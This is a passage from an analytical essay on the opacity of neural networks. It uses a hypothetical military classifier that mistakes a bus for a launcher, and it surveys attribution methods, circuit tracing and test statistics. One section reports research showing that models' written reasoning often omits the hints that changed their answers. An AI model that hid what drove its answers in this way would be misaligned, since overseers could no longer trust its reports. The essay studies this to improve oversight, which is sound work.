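A pressure mine, by contrast, has a rule that anyone can learn in a minute: enough weight on the plate sets it off. But nobody can say who will step on it or when, because this depends on who walks there. Beisbart mentions the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, yet people find it very hard to understand how the later patterns arise. Knowing the rules therefore doesn't guarantee that people can predict or understand the results.

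Some writers on weapons use "predictability" both narrowly, to mean knowledge of how a system works, and broadly, to mean knowledge of what will result, which can cause confusion. The broad sense is more useful here, and in that sense an army can make a system more predictable without making it less opaque. For example, it could restrict the classifier to a closed military road where no buses run, which would stop mistakes about buses but leave the weights just as unreadable.

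*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises findings by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, including those of Holland Michel's earlier study of the black box. It reports that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable, but depend on a person's capacity to understand the system and on where it operates. A manufacturer cannot sensibly rate a system "94 per cent predictable", since the figure might hold in an empty desert but not in a market town.

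Understanding does help with prediction in situations that tests don't cover. According to Spazian and colleagues, tests cannot necessarily cover every problem that a complex system might meet in a complex environment. An engineer who knows that the classifier relies on dirt roads can predict that it may misclassify a long bus on a farm track, even if no test included one. With only the test results, the engineer can predict that the classifier will perform as it did before only if conditions stay the same, and in war an enemy has good reason to change them.

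Spazian and colleagues say that a review after the strike must establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people who used it reasonably anticipated the effects. The army's earlier test statistics are relevant only to the second question.

### The classifier under each heading

The same classifier can be opaque in most of these ways at once. The table describes a case in which the manufacturer has shared little and the army has since retrained the model.

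| Kind of opacity | To whom | In what respect | What could remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, or shallow opacity | Officer, inquiry, victims' families | What the manufacturer or the army knows and withholds | Disclosure |
| Lack of skill | Officer, lawyers, judges | What the test reports and code mean | Training, or an expert who explains them |
| Mismatch of scale, or standard opacity | Engineers as well | How the numbers amount to a reason a person could follow | Research on the network, to an uncertain extent |
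| Unsurveyable justification | Any one person | Whether all four billion sums are correct | Nothing by hand; a second computer can check them |
| Essential opacity | Every human being | Every step of the calculation, if every step is relevant | Nothing, for an unaided person |
| Difficulty of understanding | Engineers who have just trained the model | Why the bus scored 0.93, and what would have changed the score | Experiments with altered photographs, in part |
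| How it learned | Engineers | Why training settled on these weights | Saved training records and repeated training, in part |
| What it learned | Engineers and officer | Which properties of a picture raise the score | Tests that remove one property at a time, in part |
| Functional | Engineers | The rule the network has learned | The same tests, if the rule is simple enough to state |
| Structural | Outside inspectors | How the code carries out the calculation | Access to the code and its documentation |
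| Run | Inquiry | Which version, photograph and hardware produced the flag | Logs kept at the time |
| Independent of the knower | Everyone | What the overwritten version computed | Nothing now; a saved copy would have prevented it |
| Deep opacity | Everyone who holds the photographs | What the archive might reveal to future methods | Nothing while the data exist; the army can collect or keep less |

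Some rows overlap because the distinctions were not drawn as parts of a single list. Learning what the network responds to, for example, would also partly provide functional transparency. Most entries in the last column are ordinary measures that take money or time. Three rows contain the word "nothing" with no easy way round it for the person concerned: essential opacity, the lost version and deep opacity. But none of these implies that people can never find out why a properly preserved classifier gave a bus a high score.

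### What "in principle" can mean

People often call neural networks opaque in principle, and Wood and Rebera say the same of virtually all systems trained on large datasets. Whether they are right depends on what "opaque in principle" means.

Calling a neural network epistemically opaque may mean that no human being can know every step of its calculation. This is true, and it fits Humphreys's notion of essential opacity if every step counts as relevant. But it is also true of the four-colour proof and a large company's payroll, so it does not set neural networks apart. Humphreys wrote that no human or group of humans could "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and San Pedro reads this as a statement of essential opacity. For groups, "in practice" is certainly the better phrase. Ten thousand clerks who each checked one sum a second, eight hours a day, would get through the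 classifier's four billion sums in two weeks. No single clerk would know every sum, but together they would have checked them all. A computer does the same job with far less effort, and Beisbart leaves open whether a person working with a computer should count as the knower. If so, the number of steps no longer prevents someone from knowing them all.

Humphreys also mentioned the speed of the computations. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards.

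The inside of a network can be inspected, though some people seem to mean that it can't. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always examine and explain a software system's mechanisms, and can also understand the system through its design and purpose, or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. He blames black boxes on the powerful institutions that keep systems closed. He is right about access, and his point is useful against a manufacturer that claims its system is a mystery. But he makes explanation sound easier than it is, since an engineer can have the complete arithmetic and still have no reason for the bus's score.

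Another possible meaning is that a network has no reasons to give. Müller observes that when people ask why a system refused them credit, they want a justification and not just a list of causes. If machines only execute processes, then the classifier had no reason for flagging the bus, and research cannot uncover one. This would be a barrier of principle, but it is odd to call it opacity, since nothing is hidden. Müller does not expect an AI system to explain its reasoning. He thinks the present aim is to enable the people who use it to explain the decisions they based on it.

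One version of the claim is that some networks follow rules that have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Counting shows that such rules are possible. Suppose a rule sorts vehicles by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the vehicle is long and whether it stands on dirt. Ten facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and the rule labels each combination "launcher" or "other", so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules. Any given binary code has fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup> descriptions shorter than 1,000 digits, so at most one rule in 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, can have a description that short. For nearly all the others, a person can do little better than list all 1,024 answers.

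However, training favours patterns that recur in the examples rather than picking rules at random, and such patterns often have short descriptions. The two-weight model learned a rule that can be stated in four words. A large network may have learned thousands of rules like that one, a tangle that nobody could summarise, or a mixture, and we cannot tell which from the counting argument. An inquiry also doesn't need a summary of the whole network. Even if the complete rule is too long for anyone to read, investigators may still be able to establish that this bus would have scored 0.2 if it had been standing on asphalt.

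## How much opacity can explanation and interpretability methods remove?

An investigator can use altered photographs only to test her suspicions, and she may not know what to suspect. Researchers have three main ways to help. Attribution methods mark the parts of an input that influenced the output. Readable models replace the network with a rule that a person can follow in full. Interpretability researchers examine the trained network itself to find out what its internal parts compute.

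### Attribution by hand

An attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. With a photograph, software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, in which the most influential pixels are brightest. The arithmetic is easy for a linear model, a weighted sum like the earlier one with two yes-or-no inputs:

score = 0.1 + 0.3 × long + 0.5 × dirt

Suppose half the vehicles in the training photographs are long and a fifth stand on dirt. The average score is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The bus is long and stands on dirt, so it scores 0.9, which is 0.55 above average. To divide up the 0.55, the method multiplies each weight by the difference between the bus and the average vehicle:

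- long: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- dirt: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40

The road accounts for most of the excess. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give these figures if they use the training photographs as their baseline, or standard of comparison. The investigator can also divide 0.40 by 0.8 to recover the weight of 0.5, and so predict that the bus would have scored 0.4 on asphalt.

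This no longer works when the score can rise and then fall. Suppose two other models consider only a vehicle's length, and the training photographs show equal numbers of vehicles of four lengths:

| Length | 6 m | 10 m | 14 m | 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Model A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score from Model B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both models give a 14-metre bus a score of 0.5, and both have an average score of 0.35. Length is the only input, so the whole difference of 0.15 is attributed to it in both cases. The investigator asks whether a shorter bus would have been safer. A 10-metre vehicle scores 0.1 under Model A and 0.8 under Model B, so the answer is yes for A and no for B. She cannot tell from the attribution of 0.15 which model she has.

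Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the difficulty is general among methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score in a given case and its average score. In a linear method, if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem shows that, for any input and any two ways the score might respond to a small change in it, there are two models that respond in those two ways but receive the same attribution. Someone who relies on the attribution alone must reach the same verdict about both models, so she has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

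The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the baseline includes examples outside the range she is asking about, and that the type of model can bend in a few places. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions, but linear models fail the last one. The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might seldom produce such pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples, they used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output reacted to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the score at the example, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as the inputs, however,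 and an investigator would rather ask about roads and luggage racks, so the results may be too pessimistic for the bus case.

Querying the model repeatedly does work. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a network reacts to ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the network's score cannot change faster than its inputs do, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90 per cent of the networks that react, with no false alarms. At a hundred pictures a second, that takes less than four minutes. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method can test for a suspected watermark but cannot search all 150,528 numbers in a photograph.

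Retraining a classifier can also change which inputs an explanation ranks as most important. Launchers on dirt roads also raise dust, and a classifier could learn to rely mainly on the road or mainly on the dust. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs occur together like this, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. The core of the proof assumes only that training can produce two good models that rank the inputs in opposite ways. Any ranking that stays the same for both models must misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent.

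Such an average could help an army learn what classifiers of this type usually rely on, but it would not help the bus inquiry, because only one model flagged the bus. The theorem allows a faithful ranking for that model, which investigators could produce if a copy of the model was saved.

### The husky, the flute and readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published a picture of a husky with two heatmaps, one marking the evidence that it showed a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it showed a transverse flute. The two heatmaps looked almost the same. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but the same pixels can count for or against almost any label. If the heatmap for a picture of a bus highlights the wheels and the ground beneath them, the model could be responding to the dirt, the shadow or the mud on the tyres.

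Heatmaps can still expose some mistakes at a glance. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) mentions a system that recognised pictures of horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the images. If the heatmap highlights a corner of the picture where there is no horse, an engineer can see that something is wrong without a theory of what the network is doing.

Rudin concluded that when much is at stake, people should use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She argued that an explanation that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age, sex and past offences. It does about as well as COMPAS,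 a secret commercial program that American courts have used for the same purpose.

Many developers had come to see a trade-off between performance and explainability. DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Mohan reports that researchers in the field found readable models hard to apply to real tasks at scale, and that the best-performing systems were the hardest to explain. She adds that a higher-performing system is not necessarily more accurate or less biased, because its flaws are also harder to detect.

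Both sides are right, but about different kinds of input. A rule list needs inputs that already mean something, such as a person's age. A single pixel's brightness doesn't, so something must first turn the pixels into features such as "long" and "dirt", and that is usually another network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a person can see which example each part resembled. This removes some of the opacity, but the network still determines what counts as a resemblance, and a person may not be able to tell whether a patch of road matched a stored launcher because of its colour or its texture.

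Rudin's argument is strongest for the later steps of a targeting system. The rule that combines a classifier's score with the time of day and earlier sightings has only a few meaningful inputs. A manufacturer that uses a large network for that step too should have to show that a readable rule does worse.

### Tracing a computation inside a language model

Interpretability researchers do not want to replace the network. They look for the internal features that took part in producing an output, and for the connections between those features, which together they call a circuit. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for language models that works roughly as follows:

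1. Researchers train a more readable component to imitate the parts of the model in which single units take part in many concepts. It has far more features than the original has units, and only a few are active at once.
2. They put this component in place of those parts, which gives them a "replacement model", and run a prompt through it.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the result as an "attribution graph".
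4. They work out what the features stand for, group those with similar roles, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

The third step resembles the attribution for the linear model. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the strength of a connection is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by its effective influence on the later one. If a feature has an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The replacement model is built so that this multiplication holds for one prompt at a time, which means the researchers must draw a new graph for each prompt.

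Naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands takes two steps. A successful graph would show features for the tower contributing to features for France, which contribute to "Paris". This would show that the model used France as an intermediate step and did not simply associate the tower with Paris.

The method is only partly successful. In the original work, the replacement model and the real model agreed on the most likely next token for about half of a varied set of prompts. In a 2025 companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph leaves out some of the computation. Other laboratories have since confirmed the approach is usable. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic,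 Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They compare the work to biology, in which scientists study mechanisms nobody designed, and the comparison suggests steady, piecemeal progress.

Labelling the features used to take hours of human work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, say that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people interpreting features in an ad hoc way, and they present a fully automatic alternative. It recovered sensible circuits on tasks that people had already analysed, and found groups of features responsible for a trick that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. The groups included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals.

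The figure is impressive, but the researchers knew what the intermediate step should be. Nobody knows in advance which steps should lead from a photograph of a bus to a score of 0.93. Patel and colleagues also tried a more open-ended search. They automatically labelled 1,000 graphs and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. An army could use a similar method to decide which of a month's flags its engineers should examine.

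Researchers are also trying to translate the numbers inside a model directly into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such method, partly because the output of older tools is hard to read. An investigator would find a sentence more convenient than a graph with hundreds of connections, but also easier to believe, so she would need to check it by changing the features it mentions.

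### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to be the easiest kind of explanation to use, since an officer can read it without any tools. To test whether this reasoning is reliable, experimenters need cases where they already know what influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per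 cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty.

These models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages may not hold for systems that an army would buy today. The experiment also measures only one kind of failure, and reasoning that omits a hint may still contain steps that mattered. But the experiment does show that plausible reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. In a targeting system, the hint might be an earlier, mistaken flag in the database. The model's summary might then describe the vehicle's length and its position near a known launch site without mentioning the flag.

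An engineer who suspects that the flag affected the output can delete it and run the system again. The problem is harder when the engineer has no particular input in mind, because nobody knows what the reasoning may have left out. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* proposes to trace the circuits behind selected words in the reasoning and look for mismatches between the circuits and the reasoning. This could give an engineer something to follow up, but it would have the same gaps as circuit tracing.

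### Several circuits for one answer

People who ask which parts of a network produced an output usually expect a single answer. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example in which there is more than one. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six units, of which four are enough to show the problem:

- Unit 1 copies the second input.
- Units 2 and 3 each copy the first input.
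- Unit 4 is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

The output is 1 if an odd number of the units are 1, and for the whole network this always equals the second input. Unit 1 alone gives the same output, and so do Units 2 and 4 together. For instance, if the inputs are 1 and 0, Units 2 and 4 are both 1, and because two is an even number, the output is 0. The two circuits share no units, and each reproduces the network's output for every input.

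Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same thing in real language models. He asked three small models two-step questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower. While a model worked on the full question, he overwrote 12 of its neurons with the values they had when it was answering only the first step, "France". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In most cases a few neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 there were two groups with no neuron in common, each enough on its own. Such separate groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more sure (4 of 13), although he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

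Another of his experiments shows how tests of circuits can mislead researchers. In a still smaller model that answered questions about capitals, he found 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capitals hardly changed the preference, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they held any information about Paris in particular. An investigator who found similar neurons in the bus classifier might report that they represented a launcher, when in fact the classifier depended on them for every photograph.

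The wording of prompts can also alter the result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which one discovery method produced markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour.

Having several possible circuits is less of a problem for an inquiry than for a theorist. If two groups of neurons each respond to the dirt road, and either would have produced the flag, it makes no sense to ask which was really responsible, but the road still raised the score. The second group matters more to the engineers who have to repair the model, because removing one group may leave the other in place. They should test the repaired model on new photographs of buses on dirt, rather than treat the removal of one circuit as proof that the repair worked.

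### The cost of finding a circuit

Yavuz could test every subset of neurons because there were only 12. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets, so 100 neurons have about 10<sup>30</sup>. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 40 million billion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether a cleverer search could avoid this. One problem they study is finding a circuit, with no more than a given number of neurons, that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on one input. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the network would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most experts believe that none exists, but no one has proved it. Finding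 a circuit that works for every possible input is probably harder still. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard to find the smallest part of a photograph that is enough to fix a network's output, whatever the rest of the photograph shows. This holds even for a network with a single layer between input and output.

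These proofs cover the worst case for plain layered networks. A trained classifier might have structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. More importantly, an inquiry has little need for the *smallest* circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, along with at least one neuron whose removal breaks that circuit. The circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, which makes it tedious to read, but it gives an engineer somewhere to start.

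Hadad and colleagues address a different weakness. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and it may stop matching the network when the picture changes very slightly. Their method runs the circuit alongside the full network and uses verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every picture in a small region around the sample. On standard vision models, the circuits it found were much more robust than those from ordinary sampling, which even tiny changes could break. An investigator could use such a guarantee to confirm that an explanation of the bus photograph does not depend on slight noise in the image. But the guarantee covers only the region she chose, and a photograph of the same bus from another angle would probably lie far outside it.

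### Which limits would stop an inquiry?

Some of these barriers exist in principle, so better software or further research will not remove them. A SHAP value alone cannot show how a flexible model would respond to a changed input, because two models with opposite responses can have the same value. No ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on them in different orders. When several circuits each produce the output, none of them can be identified as the only one.

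All three rule out a certain form of explanation, but investigators can still experiment on the model that flagged the bus. Müller observes that people who ask someone to justify a decision want justification up to a point, not complete transparency. They expect more in a courtroom or when safety is at stake. An inquiry may well have met that standard if it can show that the bus would have scored 0.2 on asphalt and that the manufacturer had no photographs of buses on dirt.

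Most of the other limits are practical. Circuit tracing gives a satisfying account of only some prompts, written reasoning leaves things out, and much of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Better methods could change all of this. The limit set by the hardness results is more lasting, because if the experts' belief is correct, no method will be fast for every network, however much is spent on it. But these results do not show that any particular network is impossible to explain. An engineer's network may happen to be an easier case, or a rough circuit may be enough.

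The officer has a harder task than the investigator, who has one photograph to examine and one error to explain after the strike. Before it, the officer needs to know what else could make the classifier go wrong. With 256 levels of brightness for each number, there are 256<sup>150,528</sup> possible photographs, too many to check. Even if engineers have ruled out dirt roads, dust and luggage racks, the next bus may still score 0.93 because of something none of them thought to change.

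## Can it be reasonable to rely on a system that nobody can explain?

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and most drivers could not explain how their brakes work. The officer in the bus case cannot rule out every hidden cause of a mistaken flag. If she uses the classifier, she needs a reason to rely on it other than an explanation, and the obvious candidate is that it is usually right.

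### Justification without transparency

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turn this thought into a theory called computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are therefore justified in believing the result of a reliable computer simulation, even if no human could ever check its steps.

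Goldman illustrates the theory with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Reliability is therefore a tendency, and past successes are only evidence of it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and stresses this point. An algorithm is reliable if it would usually give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet.

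How could anyone know that a system has such a tendency? Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the software correctly carries out the intended calculation, and validation compares the results with the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one case, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of them built from individual people and the other from travel between populations, served as checks on each other.
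- *A history of successes and failures* with similar systems.
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Most of these sources give less support to the bus classifier than to a simulation. Verification would only recheck the arithmetic. Engineers could train five different networks and find that they agree, but if all five learned from the same photographs, they may all have learned to associate dirt roads with launchers. The classifier's record in the field is useful evidence only if somebody inspected the wrecks, because if the army counts every vehicle it destroys as a launcher, the record will look perfect even if some were buses.

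Durán and Formanek anticipate this kind of problem. They require that each source of reliability be reliable itself, which Goldman's theory does not, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks should end. Beisbart objects that validation does not reduce opacity as they define it, since a simulation can match the world even when its steps cannot be checked. He is right, but the officer only needs a justified belief about the vehicle, and according to the theory she can have one while the classifier stays opaque.

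A high test score is not enough to justify relying on a system, and Durán gives an example. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained an image network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95 per cent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the pictures. Durán accepts that the network sorted these photographs well, but denies that its output justified anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. Engineers can obtain high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings, and facial traits alone do not justify a belief about crime. Durán argues that reliability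 must also come from sound scientific practice and from a community able to reject bad results, as it does with a microscope.

He adds that transparency would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. This conclusion seems hasty. If engineers had found that the network was responding to shirt collars, they would have had an excellent reason to stop believing its outputs. Durán himself allows that a defender of explanations could make a similar argument. An explanation can undermine a belief even if it could not have justified it. Finding out about the dirt roads would not show that any particular flag was correct, but it would give the officer a reason to doubt flags on farm tracks.

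### The argument from medicine

The best-known case for putting accuracy first comes from the philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. London points to drugs such as aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium for half a century to steady patients' moods without being certain why it works. He thinks it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. If an interpretable model misses tumours that an opaque one would have caught, some patients will die as a result. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if it has no benefit to offset that risk.

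Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomies because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, and researchers could establish this by counting what happened to the patients, without needing a better theory.

A test result justifies relying on a model for the decision that the test covered, but it may be worthless for a related decision. The model in the pneumonia study ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk. That is correct under the usual treatment, which for them is intensive care, but the model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that treatment.

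Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output helps patients only if a doctor interprets it and acts on it. Experts often reject advice from systems they find opaque, even after seeing them perform well, though people can also accept too much advice. Some pathologists in an interview study wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine, and thought it needn't be very accurate. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore do patients more good than a more accurate one they don't. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues similarly that after-the-fact explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, even if they only approximate what the model does.

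Neither London, who favours accurate models, nor his critics, who favour readable ones, have shown that their choice usually produces better results. Both sides need evidence about how well doctors and software perform together. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

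Medicine also has a safeguard that the officer may lack. In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) argues that an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or harmless needs no explanation, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, which shows independently whether the algorithm was right. The officer may ask for another drone pass or a patrol to check the flagged bus, but if she can't get one, the flag won't be tested until the strike.

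### What 300 flawless trials can establish

Suppose the army tries the classifier on 300 vehicles and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a fairly good system can get through 300 trials by luck. If the chance of an error in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent would complete 300 trials without an error slightly less than 5 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049), and a worse one would do so even less often. The result therefore supports an error rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In general, *n* trials without an error support a rate below about 3/*n* at that confidence level. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials without an error, which will take more than four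 years if it stages 20 a day with real vehicles.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that this particular classifier is good enough. If manufacturers submit twenty classifiers that each make one error in 100 trials on average, about one of them should pass with a perfect score. An army that buys the one that passes will still have a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate.

The trials also have to be independent, and 300 photographs may amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Suppose they show only ten vehicles, photographed 30 times each, and the classifier gets either all or none of the pictures of a given vehicle right. The army then has ten independent trials, which support only the conclusion that the classifier's error rate is below 26 per cent.

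An average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. If three of the 300 separate vehicles were buses, the army has tested the classifier on only three buses. A classifier that got 63 per cent of buses wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of classifying all three correctly. The officer could then truthfully say that the classifier had never made a mistake in testing, while knowing almost nothing about how often it misclassifies buses.

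Engineers can run 30,000 stored photographs through a network in minutes. The harder part is getting 30,000 correctly labelled photographs that resemble the roads where the army will fight. Engineers also have to test the network again every time they retrain it. The same constraints apply to a legal review of a new weapon.

### Twenty launchers among a thousand vehicles

Even with a well-supported error rate, the officer also needs to know how common launchers are to judge how much to believe a flag. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the roads in an area and 20 are launchers. The classifier detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles.

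| | Launchers | Other vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | about 20 | about 39 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 960 | about 961 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About half the flags are wrong because the low false-alarm rate applies to 980 vehicles, while the high detection rate applies to only 20. The classifier could be advertised as 98 per cent accurate, since it classifies roughly 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 980 right.

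The officer's classifier had a much better record in the field, where 97 of every 100 flags were launchers. The same detection and false-alarm rates could have produced that record if the army had been using the classifier where launchers were far more common. Among 1,000 vehicles, 405 of them launchers, it would flag about 385 launchers and 12 other vehicles, so 97 per cent of its flags would be correct. If the army then moved it to the ordinary roads in the table, only about half of its flags would be correct, even though its weights and its ability to tell launchers from lorries would be unchanged.

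For the figure to return to 97 per cent on the ordinary roads, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700 vehicles. The army would need about 5,000 error-free trials on vehicles other than launchers to support that rate.

Adding a second source of evidence usually takes fewer resources. Suppose an analyst checks the 39 flagged vehicles against radio intercepts, her detection and false-alarm rates match the classifier's, and her errors are independent of its errors. She will confirm about 18 of the launchers and, on average, fewer than one of the other vehicles. Running the same photographs through the classifier again would flag all 39 vehicles, including those that are not launchers.

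### When the enemy adapts

These calculations use fixed error rates, as if each new vehicle were drawn from the same population. In war, the enemy partly controls that population. Launcher crews can notice that launchers on dirt roads are the ones that get hit without knowing anything about neural networks. They can park on asphalt, hide under bridges or throw a tarpaulin over the back.

Suppose this cuts detection from 95 per cent to 40 per cent. Among the same 1,000 vehicles, the classifier now flags 8 launchers and still flags about 20 other vehicles, so fewer than three flags in ten are correct. The army may not notice for a while, because staff officers could take the fall from 39 flags to 28 as a sign that the enemy is running out of launchers.

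The enemy can also cause more false alarms by disguising lorries. If it disguises enough of them to raise the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the system will produce 98 false flags for every 19 true ones. The 300 flawless trials show only how the system performed on the vehicles the army tested, and the vehicles now on the road are different.

There is good reason not to apply London's argument about medicine to war unchanged, because an enemy can study a system and change its behaviour to fool it. A mole looks the same whatever software the dermatologist uses, and although bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, they do not do so deliberately. An explanation is therefore worth more in war than in medicine, because it can show engineers where the enemy will try to fool the classifier.

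The conditions can also change without anyone intending it. Robbins imagines an intelligence agency that adopts an algorithm for detecting terrorists' phone activity, trained on data from al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and then wants to use it against far-right extremists. The algorithm could fail because those groups use their phones differently, even if they have never heard of it.

### Restricting where a system operates

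An army can limit where a system is used instead of trying to make it reliable everywhere. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses an idea that the philosopher Luciano Floridi borrowed from robotics, where a robot's "envelope" is the space it can reach. A dishwasher works well because its makers put a simple machine in a closed box suited to what it can do. A humanoid robot washing dishes in a sink would have to cope with whatever it found there, and might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

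Floridi uses envelopment to explain when robots succeed, and Robbins uses it to say when opaque systems are acceptable. He argues that people can do without an account of a system's inner workings if they know five other things about it. For the bus classifier they would be:

- the training data, including how many buses the photographs showed and on what kinds of road;
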